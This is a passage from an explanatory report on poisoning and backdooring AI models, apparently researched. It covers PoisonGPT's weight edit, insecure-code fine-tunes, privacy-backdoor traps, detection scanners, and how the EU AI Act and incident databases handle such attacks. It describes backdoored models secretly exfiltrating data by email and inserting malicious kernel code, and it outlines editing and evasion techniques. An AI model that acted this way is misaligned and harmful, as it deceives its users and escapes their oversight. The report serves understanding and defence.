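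Altered weights go through the same arithmetic as the original weights but produce different answers. They contain no instructions for the computer. Only tampering with the weights is model poisoning in the strict sense. An antivirus program can recognise malicious code, and an administrator can isolate the infected computer, but neither would correct a model that gives false answers.

The two kinds of attack can still lead to the same harm. Malicious code in a downloaded program can interfere with the model's training, and a poisoned model that works as an agent can run harmful commands. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned through web text ran such commands without any malware in the model's files.

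### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security demonstrated in *PoisonGPT* how someone could distribute an altered model. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered another question correctly.

They used an editing method called ROME, which treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer's weight matrix W multiplies a vector k that represents a subject, such as "first man who landed on the moon", and the result carries what the model has learned about that subject. To make the subject k* produce a new result v*, the method changes the matrix to

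W(new) = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C summarises the subject vectors that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For any other subject k, the result shifts by

(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction is close to zero unless k resembles k*, so the edit has little effect on unrelated facts. The edit requires only the sentence to change and the new answer, without poisoned documents or further training.

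Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the publisher name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h". On Hugging Face, only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under the correct name, so the deception relied on users overlooking the missing letter. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention that the model would give false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company publicly admitted what it had done.

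The original and altered models differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. This is weak evidence that the edit was well hidden, because nobody would expect a false claim about the moon to affect a test of toxic language. A broader test would probably have missed the edit too, just as broad medical benchmarks missed planted misinformation.

### Paxton-Fear's test

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model so that it wrote insecure code. Paxton-Fear lectures on security at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, a code-security company, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). TechNews and Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) both report that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

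*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, gives the fullest account of Paxton-Fear's experiments. Paxton-Fear first made a harmless change, training the model further so that it wrote code in a different style. The model kept to the new style even when directly told to return to the old one. Paxton-Fear then trained it on ten examples of insecure code, after which it regularly produced code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the computer running it. It did this even for new requests and for subjects the examples had not covered.

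Souly and colleagues needed about 30 poisoned examples, rather than ten, to plant a backdoor in a chat model, but theirs were mixed with at least 1,000 ordinary examples. Someone who alters a downloaded model chooses all the fine-tuning data, so the poisoning rate can be 100%.

Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' results for models of up to 4 billion parameters. Antipov gives no success rate and names none of the models, so the size effect is hard to compare with other experiments. Antipov also calls the change a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests, a developer who reviewed the code carefully could have noticed.

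David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, demonstrated an alteration that was harder to notice. Antipov reports that when Kaplan's altered model worked on drug development, it stole data by sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. A tester who tried other subjects would have little reason for suspicion, but a pharmaceutical company would trigger the theft just by using the model for its own research.

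### Code assistants that suggest insecure code

When a programmer accepts an insecure line from a code assistant, the flaw becomes part of the programmer's software. People who have never used the assistant may then run that software, and replacing the assistant does not remove the flaw.

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) showed how an attacker could make two early code-completion systems, one of them based on GPT-2, suggest insecure code. One attack made them suggest ECB, an encryption mode that leaves patterns visible because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of scrambled text. Others made them suggest an outdated protocol for secure connections or too little processing of passwords before encryption.

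The attacker could also target a particular developer or project. Source files often contain names, copyright notices and references to a project's own components. Schuster and colleagues created poisoned files that combined these features with the insecure choice, and added other files that had the secure choice without these features. The completion system learned to suggest the insecure choice mainly to the target. An attacker could place the files in public code collections, which is data poisoning, or fine-tune the system on them directly, which is model poisoning.

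In three case studies based on real projects, the targeted attacks raised the systems' confidence in the insecure suggestion from 0–20% to 30–100%. For one project, the GPT-2 system's confidence in ECB rose from 7% to 100%. The insecure suggestion almost always appeared among the top five. These figures don't measure how often programmers accepted it.

A developer of a code assistant might try to remove insecure examples from the training data with a static analyser, a program that searches code for known faults without running it. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanPuzzle*, hid the examples in docstrings, the explanatory notes inside a program, which these analysers usually ignore. In a more elaborate version, they also left the most suspicious word out of the insecure code. Each poisoned file had a different random word in both the trigger and the insecure code, which taught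 the model to copy a word from one to the other. When the trigger contained the missing word at run time, the model used it to complete the insecure line. They poisoned 160 of the 80,000 files in the fine-tuning set, or 0.2%.

Checking the assistant's suggestions with the same kind of analyser would still catch some flaws, because an insecure suggestion has to contain the complete insecure line. But an attacker can also have a language model rewrite the insecure code until the analyser no longer detects it.

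More recent work suggests that large projects are also at risk. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five altered models that inserted malicious code only when they worked on files from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. AISLE observes that teams typically trust a downloaded model once its output on a sample of work looks right. A sample from any other project would not have revealed the malicious behavior. The kernel runs on a vast number of servers and phones, so a flaw that passed its review could affect far more people than those who use the model.

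Older coding assistants only suggest text, which the programmer can review before running it. Coding agents can install packages and run programs themselves, so a poisoned agent can do damage before anyone has reviewed its code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's security researchers, examined how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make such agents run an attacker's code.

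### Making private data easier to extract

Poisoning can also compromise the confidentiality of other people's training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who adds records to a dataset and later queries the trained model about someone else's records.

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a hospital used a certain patient's record, labelled "ill", to train a model. The attacker adds several copies of the record labelled "healthy" to the training data. If the real record is absent, the model learns only from the copies and gives "healthy" a probability close to 1. If it is present, the labels conflict, and the model gives "ill" a noticeably higher probability. Without the copies, the real record would have made little difference if it resembled many others.

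On a standard image dataset, Tramèr and colleagues needed only eight poisoned copies, about 0.03% of the training data, to strengthen an attack that identifies which images a model was trained on. When they allowed one false alarm per 1,000 images outside the training data, the attack identified 59% of the images in it, compared with 7% without poisoning. They also hid a six-digit number in the training text of a language model. After adding 64 poisoned sentences, they needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, compared with 9,018 before. An attacker with no access to the model would need about 500,000.

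In those attacks, the attacker had to get records into the victim's dataset. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, instead tampered with a pre-trained model that the victim would download and fine-tune on private data. They altered some of its neurons to act as traps. A trap stays inactive until a training example activates it, and the next training step then changes its incoming weights by

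Δw = −η · g · x

Here η is the step size, x is the data that reached the neuron, and g is a single number measuring how the neuron's output affects the loss. The change in the weights is therefore a scaled copy of the private data. Feng and Tramèr designed the traps to shut after this step so that later training would not overwrite the copy. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights, perhaps because the victim published them, can compare them with the original weights and read off x.

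The method recovered complete individual training examples, whereas the *Truth Serum* attacks improved the odds of a correct guess. The method also weakened differential privacy, a common defence that adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. Developers often add less noise than the theory recommends, because known attacks have been much less effective than the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr's attacks came close to that worst case when training started from a tampered model. A company that added less noise than recommended would therefore also need to trust the model's supplier.

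Neither attack requires the victim's model to make noticeably more mistakes, so testing for accuracy or fairness would be a poor way to look for them.

### Malicious uploads to Hugging Face

Most of the documented malicious uploads are malware. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites JFrog, another security company, which counted 400 models containing malicious code among the more than one million on Hugging Face. That is at most 0.04% of the models, but the count includes only code that a scanner could recognise. AI-Radar's *Critical Alert* describes a more recent case in which someone uploaded malware as "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", supposedly a language model for protecting private information.

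There is much less evidence of altered weights. AISLE cites PoisonGPT as an example of the threat already appearing "in the wild", but PoisonGPT was a demonstration by a company promoting a tool for tracing models. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The lack of evidence may mean that attackers still find malware easier and more profitable, or that some models have been poisoned and nobody has a reliable way to detect it.

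### Checking where a model came from

Safe file formats only stop a model file from running code when it opens. Safetensors, a common replacement for pickle, does this by storing only the weights, as plain numbers, and a short description. It does not protect against a separate malicious program in the same download or against altered weights.

A publisher can sign a model so that users can detect changes to its numbers. The publisher's software computes a hash of the files and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the download is identical to what the publisher released. In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues compare where an attacker can interfere with ordinary software and with a model, and propose adapting Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, to models. The publisher could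 then also sign statements about the training data.

How much this helps is disputed. Semgrep argues that open weights are much harder to check than an ordinary program, because specialists can take a program apart to find out everything it does but cannot do the same for a model. It compares the problem to a lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) that secretly added a backdoor to what it compiled, including later versions of itself. Inspecting the source code would not have revealed it.

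*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, counters that a hostile version of a model is a different file with a different hash, so users who insist on the official release are safe from it. It argues that users of a closed model are worse off, because the provider can change the weights without telling them and no outsider can inspect the result.

A hash check can detect an altered copy, and would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who compared it with EleutherAI's release. But a signature identifies only who released a file, and the publisher using the name "EleuterAI" could have signed its model too. A signature also would not help if the official developer had trained the model on poisoned web text or planted a backdoor itself.

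A provenance record, which lists the datasets, code and earlier models behind a release, would narrow the search for that kind of poison. The blog suggests retraining a model from its documented data as an independent check. But Huynh and Hardouin had already pointed out that small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that retraining a large model is often too expensive. An auditor could instead compare how the two models behave, but would need to know which behaviour to test.

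### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Microsoft released a method in February 2026 for finding backdoors in open-weight language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several properties of these backdoors and a scanner based on them. The user does not need to know the trigger or what the attacker wants the model to do, as AI News (2026) points out. The scanner works in three steps:

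1. Get the model to reproduce text it has memorised. Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples, which contain the trigger.
2. Search that text for short passages that could be the trigger, and feed them back to the model.
3. Rank the passages by how strongly they produce the signs of a backdoor. The model's attention (the mechanism that weighs the words in its input) focuses unusually on a trigger, and its output becomes much less random.

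Entropy, a standard measure of randomness, shows why the last sign is useful:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word. If four words are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, H falls to about 0.24 bits. The scanner also doesn't have to recover the trigger's exact wording, because a partial or slightly altered trigger often works.

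According to Particle News' *Microsoft releases scanner to detect backdoored open weight LLMs*, Microsoft tested its scanner on models with about 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false positives. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check closed models, and it does not cover models that also handle images or sound. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. This seriously limits its use for code assistants, because an attacker's insecure code can take many forms and the output may stay fairly random. Because the scanner looks for triggers, it is not mainly meant to detect a false fact like PoisonGPT's, which appears in response to any question on the subject.

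Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. The blog's reply to Semgrep cites an Anthropic experiment on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had given backdoors. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. Such a probe detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so a scan before deployment would miss it unless the tester happened to use the trigger. An attacker's backdoors might also leave different traces from the ones Anthropic built.

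Harabor and colleagues tried to go further and switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on the questions Anthropic had used for its probes worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's result, because a signal can identify misbehaviour without causing it.

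| Check | What it can detect or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Code that runs when the weights file opens | Malicious code in other files, altered weights |
| Malware scan | Known malicious code anywhere in the download | New malicious code, altered weights |
| Signature or hash | Any change since the publisher's release | Poison already in the release, a look-alike publisher |
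| Provenance record | An unexpected dataset or earlier model, if the record is honest | Poison inside a trusted dataset |
| Microsoft's scanner | Triggers that always produce the same output | Varied outputs, false facts without a trigger, closed models |
| Probe during use | Misbehaviour similar to what the probe learned from | Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, a trigger that has not yet appeared |

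Adapters may be easier to check than complete models. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a base model, so a detector can examine the changes separately from what the base model has learned. In laboratory tests, an uneven pattern in the size of the changes was enough to distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones without running the model. An attacker who knew about such a test could try to spread the changes more evenly.

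A user can also test for the harm an attack would cause instead of searching for its trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* assumes that the defender has the weights but not the training data, and knows what kind of attack to look for. A bank that wants to use a downloaded model to assess loan applicants is in much the same position. It cannot guess every trigger, but it can submit matched applications that differ only in names, dialects or neighbourhoods, and compare the decisions. None of the demonstrations described here measured how the altered language models treated different groups, so it is unknown how often this test would expose an attack on fairness.

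## How the EU AI Act divides the consequences of poisoning

A bank that discovers poisoning in its loan model would have legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and assigns duties to their providers and deployers. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it. For example, a bank might buy a model from a software company and find a year later that poisoned training records have made the model refuse minority applicants who would have repaid. The company would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer. If the bank had built the model for its own use, it would be both.

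No single article deals with the whole event.

| Question | Article | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training data contain errors or bias? | 10 | Provider |
| Was the system accurate, robust and secure enough? | 15 | Provider |
| Were the remaining risks acceptable, separately and together? | 9 | Provider |
| Whose rights could the bank's use of the system harm? | 27 | Deployer |
| Should the bank stop using the system, and whom must it tell? | 26 | Deployer |
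| Has the system caused a serious incident? | 73 | Provider |

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the loan model, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

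The postponement covers every article in the table except Article 73, on incident reporting, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. But the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone has to report an incident with a loan model before December 2027.

Older systems are largely exempt from the Act's high-risk duties. If the company first sells the loan model before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the model's design changes significantly after that date. Later copies of the same model are also exempt, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that found that an exempt model had been poisoned would probably want to retrain it on cleaned data. The amending regulation does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant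 change in design. If it does, repairing the model would make it subject to the high-risk duties, which gives the company a reason to delay the repair. The rest of this example assumes that the model first went on sale after the duties began.

### Errors and bias in the training data

Article 10 requires the provider to manage its training, validation and test data. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, this includes examining where the data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. The provider must also look for and take measures against biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

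The article does not mention poisoning, and it applies to a false loan record whether a careless clerk or an attacker created it. Finding such a record would not prove that the company had broken the law, because the standard is best effort. Some poison contains no false records. Chang and colleagues made models less fair just by choosing which genuine, correctly labelled records to add. Checking those records for errors would not reveal the problem, so the company would have to notice the bias they caused together.

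The company may also have built the loan model on a pre-trained model whose training data it has never seen. Under the amended Article 25, the company and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Suppliers who publish components under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The company could therefore use a small, specialised open model without such an agreement.

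Testing whether poisoning has harmed an ethnic or religious minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, but EU data-protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed that exception. The 2026 amendment replaced the paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a, which already applies. It also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The bank can therefore test for ethnic bias itself, although Article 4a does not oblige it to.

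The conditions remain strict, and some could hamper an investigation into poisoning:

- The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Searching for a backdoor that treats all groups alike would not qualify.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- Other parties may not have access to the sensitive data, which could prevent the bank from sharing it with the software company.
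- The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. It could keep the resulting error rates, but not the individual records it would need to investigate a new suspicion.

The bank must also restrict reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data.

### Accidents and attacks under Article 15

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article does not require separate figures for each group, so an attack that greatly reduced accuracy for a small minority might barely change the stated figure.

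Of these provisions, only the cybersecurity paragraph mentions poisoning. It requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning attacks. The paragraph's general duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which may not include an employee or data supplier with legitimate access, the more plausible attacker for a large lender. The sentence on poisoning does not repeat that restriction, so a provider would be unwise to assume that the article excludes insider attacks.

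*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the Act's robustness requirement as covering unintentional problems, such as faults or changes in the data, and its cybersecurity requirement as covering deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, often call resistance to attacks "adversarial robustness". The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, a precursor to the Act, also included resistance to attacks under robustness, but the Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity.

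When the bank first finds the suspicious records, it may not know whether someone planted them. The refused applicants suffer the same harm either way, but the cause determines whether the Act's robustness or cybersecurity requirement applies. The provider is responsible for both and needs different evidence for each. Robustness measures can include backups and fail-safe plans, which would not show that the provider had tried to prevent or detect an attack.

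Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 does not explain how accuracy relates to robustness and cybersecurity, or what it means for a system to perform "consistently". A provider who measured consistency by accuracy on clean inputs would miss a backdoor.

Under a separate rule, providers of systems that keep learning after their release must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Poisoning could start such a feedback loop in a loan model by making it refuse more minority applicants. The bank would never find out whether those applicants would have repaid, so the next training set would contain few new records of minority customers repaying. Deleting the poisoned records might therefore not remove all of the bias.

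### What compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Compliance with it can also count towards the AI Act:

1. The AI system and its maker's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. The maker issues an EU declaration of conformity for the product.
3. The AI Act then treats the system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as the declaration covers them.

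This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act. The 2026 amendment repeated it in Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible. The text refers only to cybersecurity, so the company would still have to show that the loan model met the requirements for accuracy, robustness and data quality. A model that a bank builds only for its own use may not fall under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Article 42 contains two older shortcuts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42* page.

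| What the provider has | What it counts towards | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data that reflect the setting of use | The rule in Article 10(4) about that setting | Errors and bias in the data, all of Article 15 |
| A certificate or statement under the EU Cybersecurity Act | Cybersecurity in Article 15, as far as the certificate or statement covers it | Accuracy, robustness, data quality |
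| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity in Article 15, as far as the declaration covers it | Accuracy, robustness, data quality |

Poisoned data could qualify for the first shortcut, because an attacker's records may describe customers from the right region who apply for the right kind of loan. For the second, it is unclear how much of Article 15 a certificate should cover, because, as Nolte and colleagues note, the Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity includes accidental causes, which the AI Act assigns to robustness.

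### Judging the risks together

Article 9 requires the provider to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, this includes risks that emerge from data collected after the sale. The company would therefore have to revise its risk assessment after the bank's discovery, even if it had already considered poisoning.

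Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the requirements for high-risk systems interact and to find an "appropriate balance" between the measures that fulfil them. The rule concerns the combined effects of these requirements, not the multiple effects of one attack, but poisoning research illustrates the need for it. Chang and colleagues found that adding a fairness constraint to reduce bias could make a model easier to poison. Conversely, some defences against poisoned updates in federated learning discount updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients.

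Article 9(5) comes closer to addressing overlapping consequences. It requires the provider to reduce risks until both the residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The provider therefore has to decide whether the risks of wrong decisions, discrimination and unauthorised access are acceptable together as well as separately.

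The article leaves much of that decision to the provider. It does not define a hazard, so the provider could count poisoning as one hazard with three effects or count each effect as a separate hazard. It also does not specify how to combine the risks, prescribe a risk matrix, or refer to the guidance that the EU's data-protection supervisor wrote for EU institutions (EDPS, 2025). It sets no acceptable level of risk and no order of priority for cases where a measure improves fairness but weakens security.

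Article 9(3) also limits the risks a provider must consider to those that better design or adequate technical information could reasonably reduce or eliminate. A provider would have a weak argument for excluding a backdoor that no scanner can find if a practical measure, such as training on data from a trusted source or checking the model's decisions, could have reduced the harm.

Before the sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has already defined. If those thresholds cover only overall accuracy, a model that discriminates against a small group could pass. The provider must also consider likely effects on children and other vulnerable groups, but the article does not require a separate threshold for each group.

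### The bank's assessment of fundamental rights

The bank must make its own assessment under Article 27, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives banks and insurers as examples of deployers with this duty. Before first using the loan model, the bank must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. It must also describe how humans will oversee the model and plan what to do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules.

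The duty applies to the first use, but the bank has to update the assessment if it considers any part out of date. Discovering the poisoned records would be a clear reason to update it, because the risk to minority applicants would be greater than the bank had thought. Under the 2026 amendment, the bank may include or refer to parts of its data-protection impact assessment. That saves work, but an assessment of how the bank handles personal data may not cover whether someone has tampered with the model.

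The link between the two companies' assessments is weak. The bank must take account of the information the provider supplies, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment the provider already made. But Article 9(4) covers interactions only among the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which do not include Article 27. The software company could judge the risk of poisoning acceptable without knowing how the bank uses the model's scores. Nor would the bank need to know how the company protected its data to assess applicants' rights.

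*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, which concerns public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that EU countries may demand more. However, it describes providers' duties as fully harmonised, meaning the same across the EU. A country that wanted closer scrutiny of poisoning risks in public agencies would therefore have more freedom to regulate the agencies than to regulate their software suppliers.

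Article 27 does not require a fundamental rights impact assessment for a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. If a hospital's pneumonia model falls under the Act solely as a medical device, the hospital does not have to make this assessment, even though an attack could make the model miss disease in one age group.

### After the bank discovers the attack

If the bank has reason to think that the model presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend its use of the model and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Financial institutions can meet the article's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so it probably does not remove the duties to suspend use and report the risk.

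Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Abtahi and colleagues estimated that a hospital could take 6 to 12 months to discover an insider's attack, so a deployer that kept logs for only the minimum period might already have deleted the relevant ones.

Poisoning is not automatically a serious incident under Article 73. The definition, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reproduces with small changes, covers four kinds of harm:

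- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Discriminatory loan refusals could come under the third of these harms. An unused backdoor might not qualify, because the definition requires the system to have led, directly or indirectly, to one of them. Lower accuracy and unauthorised access do not qualify by themselves.

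If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first if it needs more time for the details.

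The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the provider must inform the authorities first. In a poisoning case, retraining the loan model could erase the evidence of what the poisoned records had done. The company could keep an untouched copy of the model and its training data for investigators.

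When an incident involves fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. If a bank provides its own loan model and already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only rights breaches. The same limit applies to medical devices. If poisoning made a diagnostic device miss pneumonia in one group, the supplier might have to report the injuries under medical-device law and the discrimination under the AI Act.

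The Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft for consultation that September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. If discrimination complaints and security breaches are reported through separate channels, an authority could find it harder to recognise when both result from the same attack.

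### Two draft standards

European standards are meant to turn these general duties into practical requirements. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The AI Act standards were originally due in April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. The two most relevant to poisoning were still drafts in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC circulated them for comment.

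The first is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC gave data poisoning and model poisoning separate chapters, each with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Another clause covers tests of resistance to poisoning. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against every attack, and it does not replace requirements for data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights. A software company that follows the whole draft could therefore still have to prove separately that its loan model treated applicants fairly.

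The second draft, prEN 18228, covers risk management as a whole. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, with separate processes for individual residual risks and the overall residual risk. It does not set the acceptable levels itself, so two companies selling similar loan models could follow the standard and accept different amounts of discrimination risk.

Germany's public enquiry on prEN 18228 ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page. The enquiry on prEN 18282 had closed in July. Both drafts carry a warning that they are not yet European Standards and may change.

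The drafts also differ in whose harm they focus on. A note in prEN 18282 associates cybersecurity risk with harm to an organisation, although the draft's introduction states that attacks can also harm people's health, safety and rights. prEN 18228 deals with harm to people and, according to CEN-CENELEC, is not for managing risks to organisations. For the loan model, a security team might rate the poisoning as minor because refusing a few hundred good customers costs the bank little, while a team assessing the effect on those customers could rate it as severe. Under prEN 18282, the cybersecurity findings are meant to feed into the overall risk assessment, so someone has to reconcile the two ratings.

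## How risk assessments count one attack with several consequences

The two teams can reconcile their ratings only if they know they rated the same attack. Existing schemes for recording AI failures make this difficult because each uses its own categories. A poisoning attack can appear as a security breach in one database and as an offensive chatbot in another, and a company's risk register may list it three times.

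### One chatbot in three databases

Three public databases cover the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by Twitter users in March 2016. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) treats it as a coordinated attack by users of the message board 4chan, in four steps:

1. The attackers reached Tay through ordinary Twitter messages.
2. Microsoft was using Tay's conversations as training data, so the messages gave the attackers access to that data.
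3. The attackers filled the data with racist and offensive language, using a "repeat after me" command that made Tay repeat anything they wrote.
4. Tay began to use similar language unprompted with other users.

The code for the last step is loss of model integrity. MITRE also has codes for harm outside the system, but it attached none of them to Tay. It attached one to PoisonGPT, the altered model that named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, because users might have lost trust in the original model's creators. PoisonGPT was a demonstration, while Tay posted abuse aimed at real people and Microsoft had to apologise. Counting harms by these codes would therefore wrongly rank PoisonGPT as more harmful than Tay.

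The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* focuses on the harm. It lists Microsoft as Tay's developer and deployer and Twitter users as the people harmed, but it does not list the attackers. Its short description mentions racist, sexist and anti-Semitic tweets but not the attack. A program classified the incident under an MIT taxonomy as exposure to toxic content, caused unintentionally by the AI. The attackers, unlike Microsoft, intended the abuse. Older labels on the same page come closer to the cause. They include robustness failure, a category for problems arising from a system's inputs, and give Tay's data source as Twitter users' input.

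In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, Twitter users hijacked another company's bot through prompt injection. The MIT label for that incident is "security vulnerabilities and attacks". A researcher who searched these labels for security incidents would find the hijacked bot but miss Tay.

A record in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) can have several labels. AVID's original taxonomy has three domains, security, ethics and performance, which roughly correspond to cybersecurity, fairness and accuracy. Its record for Tay has a security label for poisoning through ingested data and an ethics label for group fairness. The correspondence is only rough because AVID's *Performance* page puts privacy leakage under performance, whereas cybersecurity standards treat confidentiality as part of security. The same page has a code for feedback loops, in which a system's behaviour affects the data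 it later collects.

| Database | Main classification of Tay | What the classification leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Poisoned training data, then loss of model integrity | Harm to users and to Microsoft |
| AI Incident Database (MIT labels) | Toxic content, caused by the AI, unintentional | The attackers and their intent |
| AVID | Poisoning (security) and group fairness (ethics) | The size of each harm |

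A company that pooled the three databases to estimate how often poisoning happens could count Tay three times. Matching records by date would not prevent this, because MITRE's record gives the date as 23 March and the AI Incident Database gives 24 March. MITRE's record links to the other two, so an analyst who followed the links could merge them.

AVID's design can avoid such duplicates. According to the OECD, a "vulnerability" entry covers a general weakness and can have labels from several domains, while a "report" describes one example of that weakness, so several reports can belong to one entry. But Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* that the database would add only reports for now, because the field has not agreed on what counts as an AI vulnerability. The same update added 277 reports and kept older records, including Tay's, as legacy entries. It also let users apply other classifications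 to the same evidence, so a security team and a policy team can each use their own categories without creating a second record.

The type of attack is also open to interpretation. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* classifies the attack on Tay as both prompt injection and data poisoning. The "repeat after me" command fits prompt injection, since Tay could repeat a sentence without learning from it, while the later unprompted abuse fits data poisoning.

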